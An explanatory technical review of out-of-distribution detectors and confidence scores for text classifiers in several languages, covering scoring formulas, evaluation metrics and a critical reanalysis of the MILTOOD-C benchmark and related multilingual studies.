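# Robustness of text classifiers across languages: out-of-distribution detectors and confidence scores

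## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or several dozen kinds of query for requests to a bank. It assigns a class to every input, even one that fits none of them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is an add-on meant to catch such inputs. It gives each input an anomaly score, which should rise as the input departs from the classifier's training data, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Inputs are called in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and OOD if they don't. The operator decides what the system does with a flagged input, such as passing it to a person, asking the user to rephrase, or declining to act.

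Voice assistants, a standard case, have to classify the requests they support and reject the rest. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes assistants that fail badly on requests outside the skills their developers built. Training a second classifier to recognize unsupported requests would require a representative sample of everything users might say, which nobody can collect. Most of the detectors below therefore learn from in-distribution data alone.

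### From text to class probabilities

A classifier for several languages usually starts from a multilingual encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). Developers pre-train the encoder on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by hiding some of the words and training the network to predict them. Two widely used encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, are each pre-trained on text in roughly a hundred languages and use the same parameters for all of them. Developers then add a small classification layer and fine-tune the network, which means training it much more briefly on labelled examples of the task. These examples may all be in English. Using the resulting classifier on German, without training it on any labelled German examples, is called zero-shot transfer.

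Inside the encoder the text passes through a stack of layers, twelve in the common smaller size, each of which recomputes the vectors it receives from the layer before. The classification layer takes the last vector, $h$, and produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

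*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), which introduced the multilingual benchmark MILTOOD-C, describes the whole classifier as this chain of layers, logits and softmax. A detector can take its score from the softmax output or from an earlier step. The choice matters because information is lost along the way. A vector of several hundred numbers is reduced to a handful of logits, and softmax then keeps only the differences between them. One score can therefore flag a text as out-of-distribution when another score from the same classifier does not.

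### Unfamiliar content, probable errors and a change of language

An operator may want a detector to flag unfamiliar content, probable classifier mistakes, or text in another language. These are separate tasks, and a detector that does well on one may be useless for another.

The distinction between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which treats them as two related problems and tests each separately. An experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) shows how much the two can differ. A classifier was fine-tuned on RTE, a dataset of English sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and then tested on pairs from a similar dataset, SNLI. Its accuracy rose from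 75.1% to 82.0%. The experiment used the classifier's own top probability as the detection score and measured its AUROC, the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. The AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to be more confident on the new text. That is reasonable behaviour for an error warning, since the classifier was also more accurate there, but it means the score failed to detect which text was OOD.

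A score based on wording did much better on the same pair. Arora et al. fine-tuned a language model on the RTE texts and scored each new text by how improbable it was under that model, which reached 0.81. The order reversed when the new texts belonged to unseen classes. With a classifier fine-tuned on the five most frequent categories of a news dataset and tested on the remaining categories, the top probability reached 0.79 and the language model only 0.60. Arora et al. call a change in style or domain a background shift and a change in the features that determine the label a semantic shift. Papers differ in which of these they count as OOD. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, count mainly semantic shifts, arguing that a classifier can still accept a familiar class from a new corpus.

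A change of language fits neither category well. Suppose a German customer writes to a classifier fine-tuned on English complaints. The complaint may be of an ordinary kind, and zero-shot transfer may sort it correctly, yet it plainly comes from a different source than the training data. MILTOOD-C covers English, French, Spanish and German but leaves out changes of language, because they were easy to detect with every method considered. Its German results are for a classifier fine-tuned on one German dataset and tested on another. A detector could easily recognise that a text is in German and still be near chance at recognising unfamiliar content in German.

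### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. Subtracting it from one gives an anomaly score:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. It needs no extra training and no access to the inside of the model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says MSP is still not trivial to beat.

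Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to be lower for errors and OOD inputs than for correct predictions, which is enough to rank inputs. It is a poor guide when taken at face value, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class an average probability of 91% when fed random noise. A simple classifier of IMDB film reviews got 11.9% of its test reviews wrong, with a mean MSP of 74% on the mistakes, but MSP still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. It separated IMDB reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on 15 of 20 newsgroups (online discussion forums) and treated the other five as OOD, the AUROC was 0.75. All of these texts were in English, so AUROC can differ by 0.20 between OOD tests without any change of language.

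The energy score uses all the logits together. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, with their temperature parameter set to one, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}$$

Training lowers the energy of the training examples, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The log of the MSP is exactly the energy plus the largest logit, $\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + z_{\max}$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference a detector uses to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

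For example, if a classifier with three classes gives a text logits of 6, 3 and 1, the exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 426.2. MSP is 403.4 / 426.2 = 0.95, and the energy is −log 426.2 = −6.05. The table adds two more texts.

| Text | Logits | MSP | Anomaly score from MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for one class | 6, 3, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −6.05 |
| Every logit lower by 4 | 2, −1, −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.05 |
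| Strong evidence for two classes | 6, 6, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −6.70 |

Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves MSP unchanged and raises the energy by that amount. Of the three texts, the one with two strong classes is the most suspicious by MSP and the least suspicious by energy. MSP's ranking is better for catching errors, because the classifier is close to guessing between the two classes, while energy's ranking is better for catching unfamiliar content, because the text looks very much like two known classes.

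On images, Liu and colleagues found that energy clearly outperformed MSP. With the threshold set so that the detector accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the average share of OOD images it missed fell from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0% with energy. AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919. On text, the gain seems to disappear. Zhou and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.941 for MSP and 0.940 for energy with English classifiers, and on MILTOOD-C both averaged 0.83.

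One possible weakness of the energy score is that some classes get larger logits whatever the input, which *TriScore* (2026) attributes to training. *TriScore* keeps the standard energy formula but first subtracts the average in-distribution logits. Unlike MSP, energy depends on the overall level of the logits, so anything that shifts that level also changes the energy score, whether or not the content is unfamiliar.

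### Scores from the encoder's vectors

A classifier's probabilities depend on where a text lies relative to the boundaries between classes. A text can be far from every boundary, and so get a confident prediction, while also being far from all the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distance to the training data directly. Their method runs the training examples through the network, averages the vectors of each class to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how the vectors vary around their means. For a new text with vector $h$, the score is the Mahalanobis distance (strictly, its square) to the nearest class mean:

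$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance makes differences count for less in directions where the vectors normally vary more. Suppose the vectors have two independent dimensions, with variances 4 and 0.25. A text 2 units from the class mean along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although both are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance.

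Lee and colleagues justified the formula by assuming that the vectors of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. This model gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier, so the assumption is plausible for a trained network, though not proven. Later papers describe different versions. The MILTOOD-C paper writes the formula with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and Zhou and colleagues fit the means and covariance on validation data instead of training data. Two results labelled "Mahalanobis" may therefore come from somewhat different detectors.

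Maximum cosine similarity dispenses with class means and covariance. It compares the direction of the new vector with that of every stored training vector $h_i$ and keeps the best match, with a minus sign so that a poor match gives a high anomaly score:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = -\max_i \frac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

One similar training text of any class is enough to make an input look normal. The score ignores the length of the vectors and needs no labels, but computing it means comparing every new text with the whole stored set. MILTOOD-C uses the training set as the stored set, and Zhou and colleagues again used the validation set.

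On English text, the advantage of vector scores over MSP depends on which inputs count as OOD. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English encoder, on four datasets in turn and used datasets for other tasks as the OOD inputs. Average AUROC was 0.985 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.982 for cosine similarity and 0.941 for MSP. With 95% of in-distribution texts accepted, Mahalanobis distance missed 7.3% of OOD texts and MSP missed 35.0%. In a harder test, they held out one class of a dataset and treated it as OOD, and Mahalanobis distance lost most of its advantage. Its AUROC was 0.755 against 0.737 for MSP on a dataset of question types, and 0.772 against 0.764 on newsgroups.

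The harder test is probably closer to what a deployed system faces. Arora and colleagues object to benchmarks that pair datasets from different tasks, since users usually know what a system is for and rarely send a logic exercise to a film-review classifier. Requests that fall just outside the system's scope are more likely. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) examined the mistakes of a Mahalanobis detector on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant with 150 supported intents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.984 but still accepted requests to read out a friend's text message, because the assistant had an intent for sending one.

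A detector can compute any of the vector scores at any layer of the encoder. The last layer is the usual choice, but it is often not the best one.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

AUROC compares the two groups of inputs without fixing a threshold:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

It can be worked out by counting pairs. If three in-distribution texts score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD texts score 3 and 5, there are six pairs. The OOD text has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The appendix of the MILTOOD-C paper prints the inequality the wrong way round; read literally, it would put a good detector below 0.5.)

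Because AUROC is computed from pairs of inputs, it doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Researchers often also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does. When OOD is the class to be found, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on news stories, OOD texts made up about 4.5% of the data. MSP had an AUROC of 0.92 but an AUPR of only 0.56 for finding the OOD texts. When in-distribution texts were the class to be found, AUPR was 1.00.

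To compute the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), the evaluator sets a threshold at which the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class, then measures the share of the other class that it wrongly labels positive. Papers differ on which class is positive, so FPR95 can mean either the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector misses or the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags.

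| Source | Name of the measure | Held at 95% | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | FPR95 | In-distribution inputs accepted | OOD inputs missed |
| Shen and colleagues | FPR95 | In-distribution inputs accepted | OOD inputs missed |
| Zhou and colleagues | FAR95 | In-distribution inputs accepted | OOD inputs missed |
| Arora and colleagues | FAR95 | OOD inputs flagged | In-distribution inputs flagged |
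| Podolskiy and colleagues | FPR@95, in two versions | Either | Either |

Zhou's group and Arora's group even use the same abbreviation for opposite quantities, which can differ considerably. Podolskiy and colleagues report both for an older type of network with MSP on CLINC150: it flagged 31.2% of in-distribution requests when it caught 95% of the OOD ones, and missed 50.7% of OOD requests when it accepted 95% of the in-distribution ones. AUROC avoids this confusion because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

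The false alarm rate is more directly useful to an operator. It is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags at the threshold in use.

### Calibration and coverage

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success: in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

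$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 80 predictions with confidence around 0.95, of which 68 are right, and 20 with confidence around 0.60, of which 13 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

A well-calibrated classifier can be a poor detector, and vice versa. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 for every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks were often overconfident, and that dividing all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data, corrected much of the overconfidence. With two classes, this changes the probabilities but not the ranking by MSP. The correction depends on the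 held-out data resembling later inputs. A 2019 comparison discussed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate when the distribution shifts.

A system that may abstain is also scored on how often it acts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines coverage as the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, which in the simplest case is the error rate. If the system acts on 800 of 1,000 messages and gets 40 of them wrong, coverage is 0.80 and selective risk is 0.05. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. A developer can either fix the highest tolerable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise errors (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). MSP is a common score here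 too. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv used it to build classifiers that keep the error rate below a chosen level with high probability.

### One threshold in two languages

A detector can have the same AUROC in two languages but behave very differently in use. Suppose that in language A the anomaly scores of in-distribution and OOD texts follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. In language B all scores are one unit higher, so the means are 1 and 3. The two groups are equally far apart in both languages, so AUROC is 0.92 in both.

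An operator who has only in-distribution texts in language A sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of them exceed. In language B, the same threshold holds back about 26% of in-distribution texts, so coverage on these texts falls from 95% to about 74%. The detector also catches more of the out-of-distribution texts in B, about 91% compared with 64% in A. It separates the two kinds of text no worse in B than in A, but the fixed threshold produces a trade-off between false alarms and detections that the operator did not choose.

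| At a threshold of 1.645 | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| In-distribution texts flagged | 5% | 26% |
| OOD texts flagged | 64% | 91% |

FPR95 also fails to reveal the problem if the evaluator computes it separately for each language. The threshold is then 1.645 in A and 2.645 in B, and the detector misses 36% of OOD texts in both. Pooling equal numbers of texts from each language lowers the AUROC only to about 0.90, a drop that is easy to attribute to noise. The shift is clear only when the evaluator applies one threshold to both languages and counts false alarms in each. Raising the threshold to 2.645 for language B would bring its false alarms back to 5%, but the operator needs in-distribution texts in language B to find that value.

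## How large are the differences between languages, and are they caused by language?

On MILTOOD-C, the standard confidence scores do much worse outside English. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) has an average AUROC of 0.86 in English, 0.69 in French and 0.56 in German (guessing would give 0.50). But the benchmark uses different datasets in each language, and most of the English ones have more classes, so these averages can't show how much of the gap comes from language. In closer comparisons, the choice of dataset usually matters more than the language.

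### How MILTOOD-C compares languages

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* introduces the MILTOOD-C benchmark because most earlier tests of OOD detectors for text used English data and tasks with few classes. The benchmark uses a separate classifier fine-tuned on each training set and tests whether detectors can tell texts from that dataset apart from texts from another dataset in the same language. For example, detectors for a classifier of French film reviews are tested on French tweets and on Swiss court judgments written in French. Each combination of a training set and an OOD set counts as one pair. The paper is mainly about a method that combines scores from all layers of the encoder, and it treats the language differences mostly as a sign that the usual detectors are unstable.

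The ten English training sets include film reviews, newsgroup posts, questions sorted by type, and requests to banks and voice assistants. The other three languages have a smaller and rather different selection. All three have sentiment-labelled tweets and PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the two sentences mean the same thing. French and German also have the Swiss court judgments, used to predict the case's outcome, and X-stance, used to recognise whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal.

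| | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sets | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Classes per training set | 2 to 77 | 2 or 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Listed pairs | 110 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Energy score, mean AUROC | 0.86 ± 0.16 | 0.69 ± 0.16 | 0.69 ± 0.15 | 0.55 ± 0.29 |
| Energy score, mean FPR95 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The table shows results for the energy score, but in English, French and German the AUROC of MSP is within 0.01 of the energy score's. MILTOOD-C treats OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution texts that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD texts. At that threshold, the detector flags about a third of in-distribution texts in English and about two thirds in German. Spanish has the same FPR95 as German even though its AUROC is 0.14 higher, so the size of the gap between two languages depends on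 the measure.

The listed pairs add up to 176, but the paper gives the total as 180 in one place and more than 186 in another. CLINC150, the dataset with the most classes, appears only in a separate table, not in the list of pairs used for the language averages.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

The German average for MSP, 0.56 ± 0.28, looks like a detector that is close to guessing. The spread makes that unlikely. If a set of AUROC values lies between some lowest value $a$ and 1, and has mean $m$, its variance can't exceed

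$$(1 - m)(m - a)$$

The German results have a mean of 0.56 ± 0.28, and the paper's ± figures appear to be standard deviations across results. If no German result were below 0.5, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.44 × 0.06), or about 0.16. Some German results must therefore be below 0.5, with at least one around 0.4 or lower. The same conclusion doesn't follow from the French and Spanish figures.

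An AUROC of 0.2 means that the OOD text gets the lower anomaly score in 80% of comparisons. With MSP, this means the classifier is usually more confident on texts from the other dataset than on texts from its own. This can happen when the classifier's own task is hard, because its confidence is then low on many in-distribution texts, while a text from elsewhere may contain words that it associates strongly with one class. The English classifier that was more confident on SNLI than on RTE, its own dataset, was a mild case of this.

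A score with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the two groups, and reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.8. But an operator would need OOD examples to know to reverse it, because in-distribution data doesn't show that the sign is wrong. The right sign might also differ for another kind of unfamiliar text.

The German mean may therefore combine pairs on which MSP works well with pairs on which it does worse than chance. If six pairs had an AUROC of 0.84 and six had 0.28, the mean would be 0.56 and the standard deviation 0.28, as reported. That would be a different problem from an AUROC near 0.56 on all twelve pairs. The paper breaks down its results by dataset only for scores based on distance or similarity, so we can't tell which German pairs lower the mean.

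### Different encoders for different languages

The MILTOOD-C paper names six encoders, but elsewhere mentions four models: the six are the base, large and multilingual (mBERT) versions of BERT, the base and large versions of RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. The paper doesn't specify which encoders were used for which language. Of the standard versions of these encoders, only mBERT is meant for languages other than English. It therefore seems likely that the French, Spanish and German classifiers all used mBERT, while the English results average over several encoders.

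The overall averages fit this guess. Weighting the four energy results by the number of listed pairs gives a mean AUROC of 0.79, but the paper reports 0.83. A mean of 0.83 would require about 85% of the results to be in English, which has only 62.5% of the pairs. English would then have about three times as many results per pair as the other languages.

If so, part of the gap between English and the other languages could come from comparing English encoders with a multilingual one. That gap would still matter to someone who has to deploy a multilingual encoder, but it would be weak evidence about whether German is harder than English for the same encoder. MILTOOD-C's overall averages would also mostly describe English.

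### The size of the gap depends on the score

The paper's results by training set cover Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and a third score, integrated rank-weighted depth. Depth measures how central a text's vector $h$ is among the training vectors of a class. The detector draws $K$ random directions and, along each one, finds the share $r_k$ of the training vectors that lie on one side of $h$. It then averages the smaller side:

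$$\text{depth}(h) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(r_k,\, 1 - r_k)$$

A vector in the middle of the class has about half the training vectors on each side in any direction, so its depth is near 0.5. If 95 of 100 training vectors lie on one side of a vector in some direction, that direction contributes only 0.05 to its depth. A text with a low depth in every class is probably unfamiliar.

A detector can apply each of the three scores to either the last layer's vector or the logits. The next table averages the published AUROC values over each language's training sets. For these scores, the English average covers nine of the ten training sets because the breakdown omits the bank queries. The energy results come from the paper's language averages.

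| Score | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Cosine similarity, logits | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis distance, logits | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Depth, logits | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
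| Depth, last layer | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

English leads on most scores, and no language is last on all of them. German is far behind with the energy score, but it has the highest average of the four languages with last-layer Mahalanobis distance, where the best and worst languages differ by only 0.05. Results vary more between languages with last-layer cosine similarity, where Spanish is the weakest.

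This suggests that the encoders represent German texts well enough for OOD detection. The last layer seems to contain about as much useful information in German as in English, at least for these datasets. The German classifiers' logits and probabilities preserve less of this information, or preserve it in a form that MSP and the energy score don't use well.

Results also vary widely within each language, which the averages don't show. With last-layer Mahalanobis distance, results for German range from 0.61 when the classifier was trained on tweets to 0.99 when it was trained on court judgments. Results for English range from 0.64 on one of the emotion datasets to 0.93 on newsgroups. A developer who knew only the language could predict very little about how well this detector would work.

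### Could the number of classes explain the gap?

Seven of the ten English training sets have at least six classes. No training set in the other languages has more than five, and most have two. The number of classes could directly affect MSP, because a classifier with 77 classes is confident about an unfamiliar text only if one logit is well above the other 76, while a classifier with two classes only needs the text to fall clearly on one side of a single boundary. A classifier with more classes also retains more information, because it reduces the last layer's vector to 77 numbers instead of two.

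A comparison within English can test this. Three of the English training sets have two classes each: IMDB and SST-2 (both film reviews) and RTE. Cosine similarity on the logits has an AUROC of 0.78, 0.67 and 0.57 on these sets, an average of 0.67, compared with an average of 0.88 on the other six English sets. The French, Spanish and German averages are between 0.61 and 0.66, so English has almost no advantage when its training sets have as few classes as theirs.

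Cosine similarity on the logits is the closest available substitute for MSP and energy, though it is a different score. It uses the same few numbers and shows a similar gap between English and the rest. Three training sets are also weak evidence for any conclusion, and the other scores don't all behave the same way. Depth on the logits is higher for the three English two-class sets (0.76) than for the others (0.69). More classes don't always help either, since last-layer Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.77 on CLINC150, slightly below its English average.

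The number of classes is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gap in MSP and energy. To confirm this, the MILTOOD-C researchers would need to publish both scores for each training set, or train English classifiers on tasks that match the German ones.

### The same training data in several languages

A few training sets appear in more than one language, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives AUROC on the last layer, with cosine similarity first and Mahalanobis distance second.

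| Training set | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.74 |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Swiss court judgments | 0.86 / 0.82 | not included | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| X-stance | 0.76 / 0.82 | not included | 0.97 / 0.93 |

With cosine similarity, switching languages while keeping the same training set changes the result by at most 0.06 for PAWS-X and 0.08 for tweets. Replacing tweets with PAWS-X in the same language changes it by about 0.3. Results with Mahalanobis distance are less regular. They drop from 0.90 in French to 0.74 in German on PAWS-X, but they are also poor on tweets in all three languages.

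French has all four of the German training sets, so the two languages can be compared on those alone. German has a higher average than French with Mahalanobis distance (0.82 against 0.79) and cosine similarity (0.88 against 0.79), but its average with MSP is 0.13 lower.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the OOD datasets differ. The French classifiers are tested on six other datasets and the German ones on only three. The three extra French datasets include film reviews and XNLI, a set of sentence pairs for the same kind of task as RTE. These extra datasets may be harder to detect as OOD, which alone could make French look worse on X-stance.

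The difficulty of the pairs varies in other ways too. Two of the four Spanish datasets consist of tweets, so some Spanish detectors have to tell tweets from other tweets. The German court judgments are long formal documents, unlike everything else in the selection. In English, the benchmark counts two versions of TREC, a collection of questions, as separate datasets, one with 6 broad labels and one with 50 narrow ones. Two of the English pairs therefore appear to compare TREC with itself, and a detector should do no better than guessing on them.

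The researchers could have matched the languages more closely with data they already had. They used only the English part of MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants in 51 languages, and only the French part of XNLI, which is also available in German and Spanish.

### Inconsistencies in the published results

Some of MILTOOD-C's tables contradict each other, which makes the comparisons above less reliable. For last-layer Mahalanobis distance in English, the language average is 0.92, but the nine training sets in the breakdown average 0.80. The missing training set, bank queries, can't account for the difference. If all ten sets counted equally, it would need an AUROC of 2.04 to raise the average to 0.92, and the maximum is 1. Giving some sets more weight would hardly help, since only one of the nine is above 0.90. For last-layer depth, the language average is instead lower than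 the breakdown average, at 0.66 against 0.76.

This affects the choice of detector as well as the comparison of languages. In English, last-layer Mahalanobis distance scores higher than MSP by the language average (0.92 to 0.86) but lower by the breakdown (0.80 to 0.86).

The paper's overall last-layer results, which supposedly cover every language, are the same as the English ones for all three scores (0.92 for Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, and 0.66 for depth). The French, Spanish and German averages leave out the last layer, so the overall last-layer results may come from English alone. If so, comparing them with the overall 0.83 for MSP, which includes the weaker languages, favours the last layer.

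A second contradiction affects all four languages. The paper groups its results by training set and again by OOD set. In German, the researchers tested each of the four datasets against the other three, so both groupings contain the same twelve pairs and should have the same average. But with last-layer Mahalanobis distance, the average is 0.82 by training set and 0.49 by OOD set. In every language, the results by OOD set are close to 0.5 or below for nearly all detectors, including the ones the paper recommends.

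The results by training set are more believable because in French, Spanish and German they closely match the language averages for the scores that appear in both places. The results by OOD set probably contain an error or measure something that the paper doesn't explain. In English, it isn't clear which last-layer results to trust. The finding that last-layer Mahalanobis distance hardly varies between languages depends on the breakdown. If the English average of 0.92 is right, English has an advantage of about 0.10 over the other languages.

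### Anomaly detection in English, French and Chinese

Xu, Gábor and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Anomaly Detection Algorithms in Text Data*, tested a related task in three languages. Their detectors work on their own rather than as additions to a classifier. Each one has to find the anomalous texts in a collection where 90% of the texts belong to a normal class and 10% to an anomalous one. The researchers built 17 such collections from existing datasets and ran 22 detectors on each, all with their default settings. For most of the tests, they turned the texts into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a family of encoders trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

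A simple comparison by language would again be misleading, because the tasks differ between languages. The detectors had a median AUROC of 0.768 when the anomaly was a different topic and 0.474 when it was hate speech. All four topic collections are in English, and two of the three Chinese collections are about hate speech or sexism. The median with encoders made for Chinese was 0.464, and Xu and colleagues think this choice of tasks could be the reason.

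One of their sources, a corpus of Amazon reviews, does allow a matched comparison. It has reviews in all three languages, and the researchers used the same task for each, with reviews at one end of the rating scale as the normal class and reviews at the other end as the anomalies. They also published results for two multilingual encoders, labelled mpnet and distil. The AUROC values below are averages over all 22 detectors. The last row adds English film reviews with the same kind of task.

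| Collection | mpnet | distil |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, English | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Amazon, French | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Amazon, Chinese | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| IMDB, English | 0.54 | 0.54 |

French is almost level with English. Chinese is lower by 0.10 with one encoder and 0.07 with the other. This is better evidence of a language effect than anything in MILTOOD-C, because each comparison uses the same task, encoder and detectors across languages. A shortage of data probably isn't the cause, since the Chinese collection is the largest of the three, with 25,000 reviews against 8,000 in English. But the reviews aren't translations of each other, and customers in different countries may buy different products or write about them differently.

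The effect is also smaller than the difference between two English collections. Moving from Amazon reviews to film reviews lowers the average by 0.17 with the first encoder and 0.11 with the second, even though the language and the kind of task stay the same. Across the English collections, the first encoder's average ranges from 0.45 on two collections of hateful or offensive tweets to 0.89 on Reuters news.

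The drop in performance from English to Chinese varies by detector. With the first encoder, a detector based on the distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.72 on the English Amazon reviews, 0.65 on the French and 0.50 on the Chinese. XGBOD, which also learns from labelled examples of anomalies, had 0.96, 0.96 and 0.93. The Chinese vectors therefore clearly contain the information needed to tell good reviews from bad ones, but without labels the nearest-neighbour detector can't separate the differences that matter from the many that don't. The maximum cosine similarity score resembles this detector and may be vulnerable in the same way.

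### Twelve languages with four known classes each

*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) removed one of the confounds in MILTOOD-C by giving every classifier the same number of classes. The benchmark has about 960,000 texts in 12 languages, sorted by topic. In each language, the classifier learns four topics and is then tested in three stages. Each stage adds topics it has never seen, bringing the total to between 10 and 14 topics by the last stage.

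The system has to discover the new topics by itself. It computes the energy score of every test text and sets aside the 15% with the highest energy as probable outliers. It sorts these into clusters, treats each cluster as a new class, and retrains the classifier on the texts closest to the centre of each cluster. For comparison, the researchers tested a frozen classifier trained only on the original four topics. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier labelled correctly at the first stage in six of the languages. The retrained classifier's results come from the simpler of two training methods.

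| Language | Frozen classifier | After discovering new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.517 | 0.906 |
| French | 0.340 | 0.889 |
| English | 0.570 | 0.727 |
| Spanish | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Turkish | 0.518 | 0.507 |
| Romanian | 0.452 | 0.443 |

The differences are very large, but they are hard to attribute to language. The English texts come from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, while most of the others are news articles. The Arabic classifier had 98,350 training texts and the Turkish one 9,470. Costache and colleagues also used a different version of BERT for each language, so encoder quality also varies.

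Accuracy after retraining isn't a direct measure of OOD detection either. The clustering step can fail even when the detector is good, and flagging a fixed 15% of the texts limits how many texts on new topics the detector can catch. The first English test has 21,000 texts on seven topics. The frozen classifier's accuracy of 0.570 is almost exactly 4/7, which suggests that the topics are equally large and that the classifier gets nearly all the texts on known topics right. If so, about 43% of the texts are on new topics, and a detector that flags 15% of all texts can catch at most 35% of these, however good its scores are. In Spanish, where two of six topics are new, the same calculation gives a limit of 45%.

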